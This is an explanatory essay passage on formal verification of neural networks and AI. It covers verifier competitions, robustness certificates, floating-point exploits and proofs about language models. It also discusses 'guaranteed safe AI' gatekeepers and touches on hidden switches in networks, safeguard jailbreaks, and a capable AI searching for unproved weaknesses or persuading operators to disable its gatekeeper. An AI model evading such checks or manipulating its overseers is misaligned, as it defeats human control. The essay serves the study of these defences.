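This is 0 if all three are 0, and otherwise 1. "Not p" is 1 − p. A network can therefore test a long list of such clauses, and an input that makes them all 1 solves the puzzle. The construction must also exclude inputs between 0 and 1, because setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause. The condition printed in the paper's appendix accepts one half, a faulty step that a proof assistant would have rejected. An easy fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which for numbers from 0 to 1 holds only when x is 0 or 1.

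### Reluplex

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be far from it. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy linear conditions. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as two variables, temporarily allows them to be inconsistent, and then repairs the mismatches one at a time. A repair may break something else, which then needs its own repair. The program splits into cases only after five repairs to the same ReLU. It also keeps computing bounds, and a ReLU needs no split once the bounds fix the sign of its input. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

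Earlier tools had managed networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with four hours allowed for each, two general SMT solvers answered none and two others answered two each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The realistic properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 41 | proved | 110 hours |
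| The same | 4 | no answer | |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had also shown this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

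Property 2 was false for 35 of the 36 networks tested. It says that when the intruder is distant and slow, "clear" never gets the worst of the five scores. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. They may well have been right, but no tool can check a decision to drop a requirement that a network has failed.

### Bound propagation with branching

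Today's best tools rely less on exact solving and more on cheap bounds that are better than intervals. In the tiny network, the trouble was h2 = ReLU(z) with z = x1 − x2 between −1 and 1. Over that range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h2 ≤ (z + 1)/2. Putting this into y = h1 − h2 gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1/2 + 3·x2/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

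The bound improves from −1 to −1/2 without any split because the line preserves part of the connection between h1 and h2. In a larger network, the tool uses *bound propagation*, which replaces each undecided ReLU with an upper and a lower line and carries the resulting formulas back through the layers to the inputs.

If the bound proves the property, the proof is finished. If not, the tool chooses an undecided ReLU, splits on its sign and computes new bounds for both cases. This step is called *branching*. When a bound proves the property for one case, the tool can close that case without deciding the remaining ReLUs. Closing one case after ten splits covers up to 2^290 combinations of their signs.

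A split also supplies a fact that the bounds should use. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2·x2. In the case x1 < x2, y = x1 + x2, so the tool has to show that x2 − x1 ≥ 0. Over the whole square of inputs, this expression goes down to −1. It is at least 0 only because of the split. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes how to include such a fact cheaply. The tool subtracts the quantity known to be non-negative, multiplied by some β ≥ 0:

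(x2 − x1) − β(x2 − x1)

In this case the subtraction can only make the expression smaller, so any lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original. With β = 1 the result is 0, which proves the property. A real network has one multiplier like β for every split, and the tool improves them step by step, much as training improves weights. Poorly chosen multipliers make the bound looser, but it remains valid.

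The tool alpha-beta-CROWN combines these methods and runs many cases at once on a graphics processor. The "alpha" refers to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines.

### The 2026 competition

Developers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 tools performed in July. The main track had 3,373 timed questions about 467 networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first with 3,164 correct answers.

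ACAS Xu has become one of the easy benchmarks. Three tools solved all 186 problems, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement over Reluplex.

These are alpha-beta-CROWN's results on a selection of the benchmarks:

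| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
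| VGGNet-16, image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The winner had no trouble with VGGNet-16, the largest network in the table, though some of the questions about it allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of the questions about them remained open. Transformers multiply computed numbers by each other and use other curved functions, so fixing the signs of some ReLUs doesn't turn them into linear formulas. Language models have the same basic design but are far larger.

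A tool's score also depends on how developers selected the benchmark questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, leaves out questions that a simple method could answer. Benchmark scores therefore don't show what share of all a network's properties a tool could prove.

### Who checks the verifier?

A counterexample is easy to check, but the competition has to accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. Its answers may have been correct, but the people who proposed that benchmark had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have received the same marks. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound tools.

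SobolBox works somewhat like such a program. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and if they satisfy the property, it reports a proof. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may miss the true extreme. SobolBox gave 115 of these answers for ACAS Xu, and the organisers found none wrong, so a tool can score well without proving anything.

Two benchmarks test whether the tools themselves are correct. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks as in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gave incorrect results on 14 of the 100 puzzles. The other contains networks in which its makers planted counterexamples that the usual searches rarely find. On this benchmark, the organisers penalised a tool called NeuralSAT for eight results and the winner for one.

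Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI agent Claude Code write most of Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, over two months. It gave 3,108 correct answers and no incorrect ones. This is encouraging, but it is only evidence from testing, and the program itself has not been verified. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every answer of "proved", as proof assistants do.

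### Robustness certificates

Most questions about image classifiers concern *local robustness*. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a network give it a different label. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance δ, if

every x′ whose entries each differ from those of x by at most δ gets the same label as x

A proof of this is called a *robustness certificate*. For an image, δ is often 2/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most two steps.

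Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five inputs. At the first, Reluplex found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and proved robustness for δ = 0.025. At the fifth, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1, because more ReLUs can change sign in a larger region.

A certificate covers the surroundings of one input. It says nothing about the next picture, and it doesn't show that the label is correct, since a network can be robustly wrong. Developers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that get the right label and a certificate. For the networks behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues give these figures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes:

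| Permitted change per colour value | Right label | Right label and certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These networks were specially trained to make certificates easier to prove, and the stronger certificate came with much lower accuracy. Such certificates also don't cover most of the changes that occur in camera images in practice. Rotating a picture by a few degrees usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. One benchmark covers camera movement, but its examples are shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre.

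A certificate for all inputs would be more useful. Reluplex can look for one by comparing two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs, but this doubles the number of ReLUs and requires searching the whole input range. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate for large image classifiers takes less computation and doesn't require looking inside the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify a picture x, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on them and returns the most frequent label. The noise added to each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

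Suppose f calls a noisy copy of x a cat with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then g returns "cat" for every picture within distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, R is about 0.5.

This is because moving x only moves the centre of the noise. The worst possible f has a flat boundary between "cat" and another label, and the picture moves straight towards it. If 84% of the noise starts on the cat side, the boundary is one standard deviation away, so moving the picture that far leaves half the noise on the cat side. No other shape of boundary reduces the cat share faster, so a shorter move leaves "cat" in the majority for every f.

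Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it. If f answers "cat" for 8,600 of 10,000 noisy copies, a standard inequality shows that p is at least 0.841, with a risk of at most one in 1,000 that an unlucky sample has made this bound wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore calls the guarantee probabilistic.

The two kinds of certificate therefore promise different things:

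| | Bound propagation | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified program | the network itself | the majority vote over noisy copies |
| Certainty | complete, if the tool and its arithmetic are right | a small, chosen risk of error |
| Usual limit on changes | per colour value | total distance |
| Size of network | depends on its structure | any size that can run thousands of times |

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes of total distance less than 0.5. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one colour value by almost half its range. If the change were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical input picture, each value could change by only a third of one step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual form of smoothing can certify only such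 round regions, and that later work has found limits to the method. Smoothing is also slow in use, because g has to run the network many times for each answer.

### Rounding errors

All these proofs treat the network as a formula about real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation, so a theorem about the formula can be false of the program. In the tiny network, the theorem says that y is always positive when x2 is positive. But if x1 = 1 and x2 is a billionth, a computer with 32-bit numbers rounds both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to 1, and y comes out as 0.

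The verifier, Reluplex, also rounded its calculations, using floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 basic steps and restored its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee their soundness.

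Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit floating-point errors. They took a network that others had trained and found inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims were false. They also constructed networks that caused a second kind of verifier, which relies on approximate bounds, to give wrong results.

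A dishonest supplier could go further and hide a switch in a network. Suppose one unit adds a billion, 1 and minus a billion. If a computer adds them in this order using 32-bit floating-point numbers, it gets 0, because a billion plus 1 rounds back to a billion. If it adds a billion and minus a billion first, it gets 1. Later layers can use this result to choose between good and bad behaviour. If the verifier computes 1 and the customer's machine computes 0, the verifier will examine the good behaviour but the customer will get the bad.

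Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's operations in this way, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Some of those verifiers already guarded against their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact answer. But the customer's machine may not compute the exact answer. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the formula, from practical soundness, which concerns the running network. They argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve, partly because some machines change the order of operations from one run to the next.

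One repair is to widen the bounds at every operation by the largest rounding error the customer's machine could make, in any order of addition. The proof then covers the program, but fewer properties can be proved because the bounds are looser. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) approaches the problem by bounding how fast a network's output can change when its input changes. It cites a certifier with its own formal correctness proof. Another option is to build networks that compute in whole numbers, for which the order of addition doesn't matter as long as nothing overflows.

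The competition changed its rules in 2026 for the same reason. In earlier years a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now the input must meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that this makes verdicts reproducible on the competition's machines, but that a borderline case may still get a different verdict on other machines.

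## Large language models: what could be proved

The vision transformers that were so hard to verify had about 70,000 weights, and large language models have the same basic design with billions. A language model takes text as input in the form of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. An ordinary program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

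Someone who promises to verify such a system may have any of these theorems in mind:

- *About the weights:* for example, that the model never reveals a certain password, whatever the prompt.
- *About one output:* for example, that a program the model has just written meets its specification.
- *About the software around the model:* for example, that an agent can't change files outside one folder, whatever tokens the model produces.

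Only a theorem about the weights requires anyone to reason about the model itself, and it is by far the hardest to get.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to give the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 weights, and on average they got 99.92% of all inputs right.

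The model has 64^4 possible inputs, about 17 million, so one way to prove that figure is to run the model on all of them. This is hopeless for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^47 prompts that are just ten tokens long. The researchers wanted to know how much shorter a proof becomes when people understand how the model works.

They first worked out the mechanism. A transformer's *attention* gives each position in the input a score s and turns the scores into shares, which are proportional to e^s and add up to 1. It then averages the positions' contributions, weighted by their shares. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller, wherever the two appear in the input. The model copies whatever has the largest share, which is usually the largest number.

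Knowing this structure makes most of the 17 million checks unnecessary. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 30, 7, and consider one wrong answer, such as 30. Each of the four numbers pushes the model towards 30 or away from it. Multiply each number's push by its e^s and call the result f. The model prefers 50 to 30 exactly when the four values of f add up to less than zero. If the model is right about the inputs 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, then

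f(50) + 2·f(12) + f(7) < 0
f(50) + 2·f(30) + f(7) < 0

Adding the two lines and halving gives f(50) + f(12) + f(30) + f(7) < 0, so the model is right about the original input too. The order of the numbers has a small effect, which this version ignores. The full proof assumes the worst order and needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are about 180,000 of these, not counting different orders.

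A number five below the largest gets only about 1/480 of the largest number's share. The proof can therefore be shortened further by using one worst-case bound for what any such number contributes, instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
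| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick reduces the same kind of error that weakened the interval bounds in the tiny network. This error arises when a proof adds the separate worst cases of two quantities that depend on the same number. Moving the average of one quantity into the other removes much of it.

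Better understanding also gave better bounds without longer proofs. The short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and they guaranteed higher accuracy for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to test an explanation of a network, since a poor explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof.

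The main obstacle is that small errors add up. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus small irregularities. In the real model these irregularities mostly cancel. A proof that doesn't account for this has to allow for the worst possible combination, and the resulting error is so large that the bound becomes worthless. Gross and his colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation of the cancelling exists. They found this problem inside a single layer, and large language models have dozens. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described proofs of this kind as limited to small models.

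### Theorems about larger transformers

One way to prove something about a larger model is to work on a small part of it. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, started with a model of about 8,000 weights that chooses the right closing quotation mark or bracket, and proved its choices correct on all 128 inputs for each task. He then tried a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, whose smallest version has 124 million weights. The parts he extracted kept failing on some inputs, so he rebuilt the model. He removed one kind of operation from every layer, replaced some of the attention with short programs, and retrained only what depended on those programs. In the rebuilt model, a path with three connections provably chooses between a single and a double closing quote on 1,280 fixed prompts. Somani notes that this theorem applies only to the rebuilt model. For brackets,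 he got exact results only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention units, so he could not isolate a small part.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two attention units in the first layer of an unmodified GPT-2. Earlier researchers had identified both as detectors of repeated names. The study asked whether each unit keeps attending most to the same word when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they certified this for one unit in all 60 test sentences and for the other in only one sentence, although the two had seemed to do the same job. Even changes two to four times as large are only 3 to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. Beyond the first layer, the reported results rely on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied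 by a safety factor, so I would not count them as proofs. A provable bound exists but is much looser.

The largest transformers with any substantial proved property appear to have 70 billion weights. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's reply to one given prompt passes a given check. Suppose the prompt asks for someone's private address. The model begins its reply with "Sorry" with probability 0.6 and with "The" with probability 0.3.

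1. After "Sorry", the reply ends harmlessly with probability 0.9, so at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the total passes the check.
2. After "The", the address follows with probability 0.8, so at least 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 fails it.
3. The true probability of passing therefore lies between 0.54 and 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

The program always extends the most probable unfinished reply, and its bounds are valid whenever it stops. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 replies of 32 tokens, but a few of them often account for most of the probability.

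The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B 300 prompts that combined hostile instructions with requests likely to provoke toxic text. They proved that more than 10% of replies, weighted by probability, fail the check for 279 prompts, and that at most 10% fail for one. The other 20 remained undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. Sampling replies at random, with the same limit on computing, settled only 34 prompts. The method also showed that a model can write secure code in its reasoning and still be likely enough to give an insecure answer to exceed the 10% limit. In two models that reason before they answer, this was provably true of 22% and 49% of the chains of reasoning that contained secure code.

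These results hold for one prompt at a time and for short replies. They also treat the computed probabilities as exact, so they don't address the rounding problems of the previous section. The check for toxicity is itself a trained neural network, so the theorem covers only what that network classifies as toxic. Still, a developer can use such a theorem to reject a model. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) supports only this use, because it gives a lower bound on the probability of harmful replies, which can never show that a prompt is safe.

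| Model | Weights | What the theorem covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers | 8,320 | accuracy over all 17 million inputs |
| Rebuilt model of GPT-2's size | about 124 million | one choice between two tokens, on 1,280 prompts |
| GPT-2, first layer | 124 million | the target of one attention unit, under tiny changes to 60 sentences |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | probability that a short reply passes a check, for one prompt |

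As the models grow, the theorems cover less of their behaviour. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives bounds that aren't tied to one prompt, for models of up to 70 billion weights. But the bounds are statistical, and limit only a model's average error on new data like its training data. The bound for the largest model is 0.822, where 1 would be trivial, and it doesn't rule out any particular reply. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) lays groundwork for later proofs by connecting transformers to a simpler kind of machine that theorists already know how to analyse.

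Another approach is to avoid training. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model reads a specification, such as the rule for the check digit of a card number, and writes a program that sets every weight of a small network. Because the weights have a known purpose, they are much easier to reason about. The researchers certified 12 of 15 such networks, on ranges of up to 10^16 inputs. This works for tasks that an ordinary program could also do, but not for conversation, because nobody can write down the weights for that.

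### Outputs that come with a proof

A user doesn't have to trust a model whose answers are easy to check. If a model's output states that 8,633 is not prime and gives the factors 89 and 97, the user can check this with one multiplication, regardless of how the model found the factors.

Proof assistants extend this to programs. A model can return a proof along with its code, and the proof assistant checks it, as it did with the agents' proofs about xv6 and Signal. The check also gives a model good feedback during training. David Dalrymple, a researcher who then directed a programme on such methods, points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof has to cover every case, so it is much harder to game than a set of tests. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British funder of research.)

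A proof protects only against what the specification rules out, and this matters more when the program's author is hostile. The Hoare triple for the echo server states what the array `out` must contain at the end, but a program could satisfy it and also send a copy of every message to a stranger. To rule this out, the specification has to limit everything the program may change or send. Human programmers rarely add such a feature by accident, so a specification written with them in mind may omit this limit.

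Most of what people ask of language models has no formal specification. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a legal brief. Lean can certify that exactly 82.3% of the claims in the brief, weighted by importance, have a supporting source in a given table, but not that the brief is legally sound. If a language model filled in the table, the certificate is correct even when the model misread every source, so the user still has to trust the model.

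For many useful tasks, a program can check only part of what people want. It can check that a hospital's rota gives nobody more than 48 hours a week and leaves no shift empty, and a model may find such a rota faster than a person would. The staff may still think the rota unfair, and they would have to say exactly what they mean by fair before a program could check for fairness.

### The software around the model

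Theorems about the surrounding software are the best established of the three, because most of them already exist. seL4's proofs hold whatever user programs do with the memory they can reach, so they apply unchanged to an AI agent, even one trying to escape. On Boeing's helicopter, the attackers had complete control of the camera's virtual machine and still couldn't endanger the flight. An agent could run in the same kind of compartment, and policies written in a verified language like Cedar could specify which of its requests to allow.

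A proof for a complete agent system would have to cover much more. Large models run on graphics processors, and the Linux driver for AMD's graphics processors alone has more than six million lines of code. The agent also needs some permissions to be useful. If it is allowed to send email, the kernel can ensure that it sends nothing else, but not that the emails are honest.

### Guaranteed safe AI

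Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to close this gap by proving things about the effects of an AI system on the world. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett. They argue that testing can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss what an attacker or an unusual situation later brings out. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three parts:

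- A *world model* describes mathematically what happens when the AI acts, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a guaranteed limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the pumps of a water tank. Each minute it may change the level by any amount from −5 to +5 cm. The world model is that rain and rivers add between 0 and 3 cm each minute. The specification is that the level L never exceeds 100 cm. A small program, the *gatekeeper*, receives each proposed change u before it takes effect. If L + u + 3 ≤ 100, the gatekeeper allows the change. Otherwise it pumps out 5 cm.

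The proof is an invariant argument. Suppose L ≤ 100 now. If the gatekeeper allows the change, the new level is at most L + u + 3, which the test has shown to be at most 100. If it doesn't, the new level is at most L − 5 + 3, which is less than L. So the tank never overflows. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses u, so the AI could be a language model with any number of weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read.

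The proposal's modest claim is that such guarantees are possible for particular systems, and the tank shows that this is true for simple ones. It also makes the more ambitious claim that the approach is necessary, and plausibly feasible, for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities in general. The paper's own examples show how large the gap between these claims is. For translating code from C to Rust, it gives an exact specification, that both programs do the same thing. For medical diagnosis, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases", which only restates the goal.

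In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious weakness, because proofs about even simple software took experts years. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to do most of that work, and for software this has largely happened. They also raise the remaining objections, which concern the specification and the world model.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA began funding this idea in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. It planned to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a gatekeeper for other AI systems. It also hoped to create a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

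In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train specialised AI models for the job. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, restated the programme's aims in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million meant for training models now goes to open-source tools with which many AI agents can build and check proofs together. International agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One candidate for a first demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet.

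The tools would include a database that accepts a theorem only with its proof. For systems that contain neural networks, the programme is betting on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. A simple example is a quantity that decreases at every step, like n − i in the echo loop. AI would search for the certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. Ammann expects the specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to trust, and part of the programme develops ways to help people write and question them.

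The restated programme, which ends in 2027, is much closer to the work on Signal than to a guarantee about general AI. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it isn't evidence that the original plan was impossible. But the best-known attempt to build gatekeepers will end without testing the ambitious claim. Ammann also lists as an open question how much the programme can gain from AI agents if they turn out to be less reliable or harder to steer than today's.

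### Defining harm

The tank's specification is one inequality, which allows the AI to empty the tank and leave a town without water. An engineer can add a minimum level, but "do no harm to the town" has no such formula. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. The same advice may help one person and hurt another, so the specification would need a detailed model of the people who receive it. Forbidding advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

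If a specification replaces harm with something measurable, a capable system may meet it in the easiest way without preventing harm. For example, it could meet a limit on hospital admissions by making it harder to get into hospital. Learning a definition of harm from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because different definitions can fit the same data, and the learned definition is usually another network that nobody can read.

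The proponents answer that many systems don't need a general definition. A machine that makes DNA could be proved never to make certain pathogens. A household robot could be held to a low speed near people, a rule that is stricter than necessary but easy to state. They expect AI to help by finding cases in which two candidate specifications conflict. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs.

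The first answer is convincing for the modest claim but doesn't help with the ambitious one, because a slow robot can still hand someone the wrong pills, and the list of rules against such mistakes has no obvious end for a general assistant. The comparison with other approaches is only partly fair. Developers who train a model towards a flawed goal normally keep testing it and may notice the flaw, whereas people may stop looking for flaws once they have a proof that a system meets its specification, even if the specification is wrong.

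### Modelling the world

The proof about the tank fails in a storm that adds 4 cm a minute. For systems that deal with people, markets or ecosystems, a sufficiently accurate world model may be impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take this uncertainty into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, the specification holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε for the tank is one in 100,000 per minute, the guaranteed probability is 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year. The real risk may be far lower, since not every storm causes a flood, but the proof can't establish that. ε must also be estimated, usually from past observations, which have the weaknesses that the proposal criticises in testing.

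For the most dangerous cases, they also reply that accurate prediction of the world must be possible, because an AI that could take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. I find this unconvincing. Such a system might contain an accurate model that no person can inspect, and the proposal needs one that people can inspect. Causing damage also takes less knowledge than ruling it out, because an attacker needs to know about only one weakness, while a defender has to know about all of them.

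The researchers suggest that the world model should allow for a whole range of human actions rather than predict what people do. seL4's proofs treat user programs this way, very successfully, but the approach leaves fewer things provable. If people may move in any way, nobody can prove that a robot arm never touches a person, because someone may run into it. The objection is therefore a reason for wide safety margins in a controller with a few well-understood inputs, but it remains unanswered for an AI that acts freely in society.

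### What the proof leaves out

Even a good world model can differ from the world. If the sensor in the tank sticks at 60 cm while the water rises, the gatekeeper will keep approving changes. This is Fetzer's old objection to program verification. The proponents reply, much as Barwise and Klein did, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about reality, and that in a world model these are at least written down where people can criticise them. They also want the system to compare its observations with the model while it runs. If the level doesn't respond to the pumps as predicted, a backup controller can take over.

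This is a good reply to the claim that such proofs are useless, since the definition promises safety only relative to the world model. The reply is weaker when the system being controlled is itself clever. Nothing in a bridge searches for the loads its designers forgot, but security researchers found Spectre and KRACK in places the proofs had left out, and a capable AI could search in the same way. A runtime monitor helps only if it observes the relevant quantity in time to act.

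The proposal's definition requires the world model to include every effect of the AI that matters for the specification. The pump controller produces one number a minute, so engineers can nearly meet this requirement. An AI that talks to the tank's operators might persuade one of them to switch off the gatekeeper, and the world model would have to include that possibility too.
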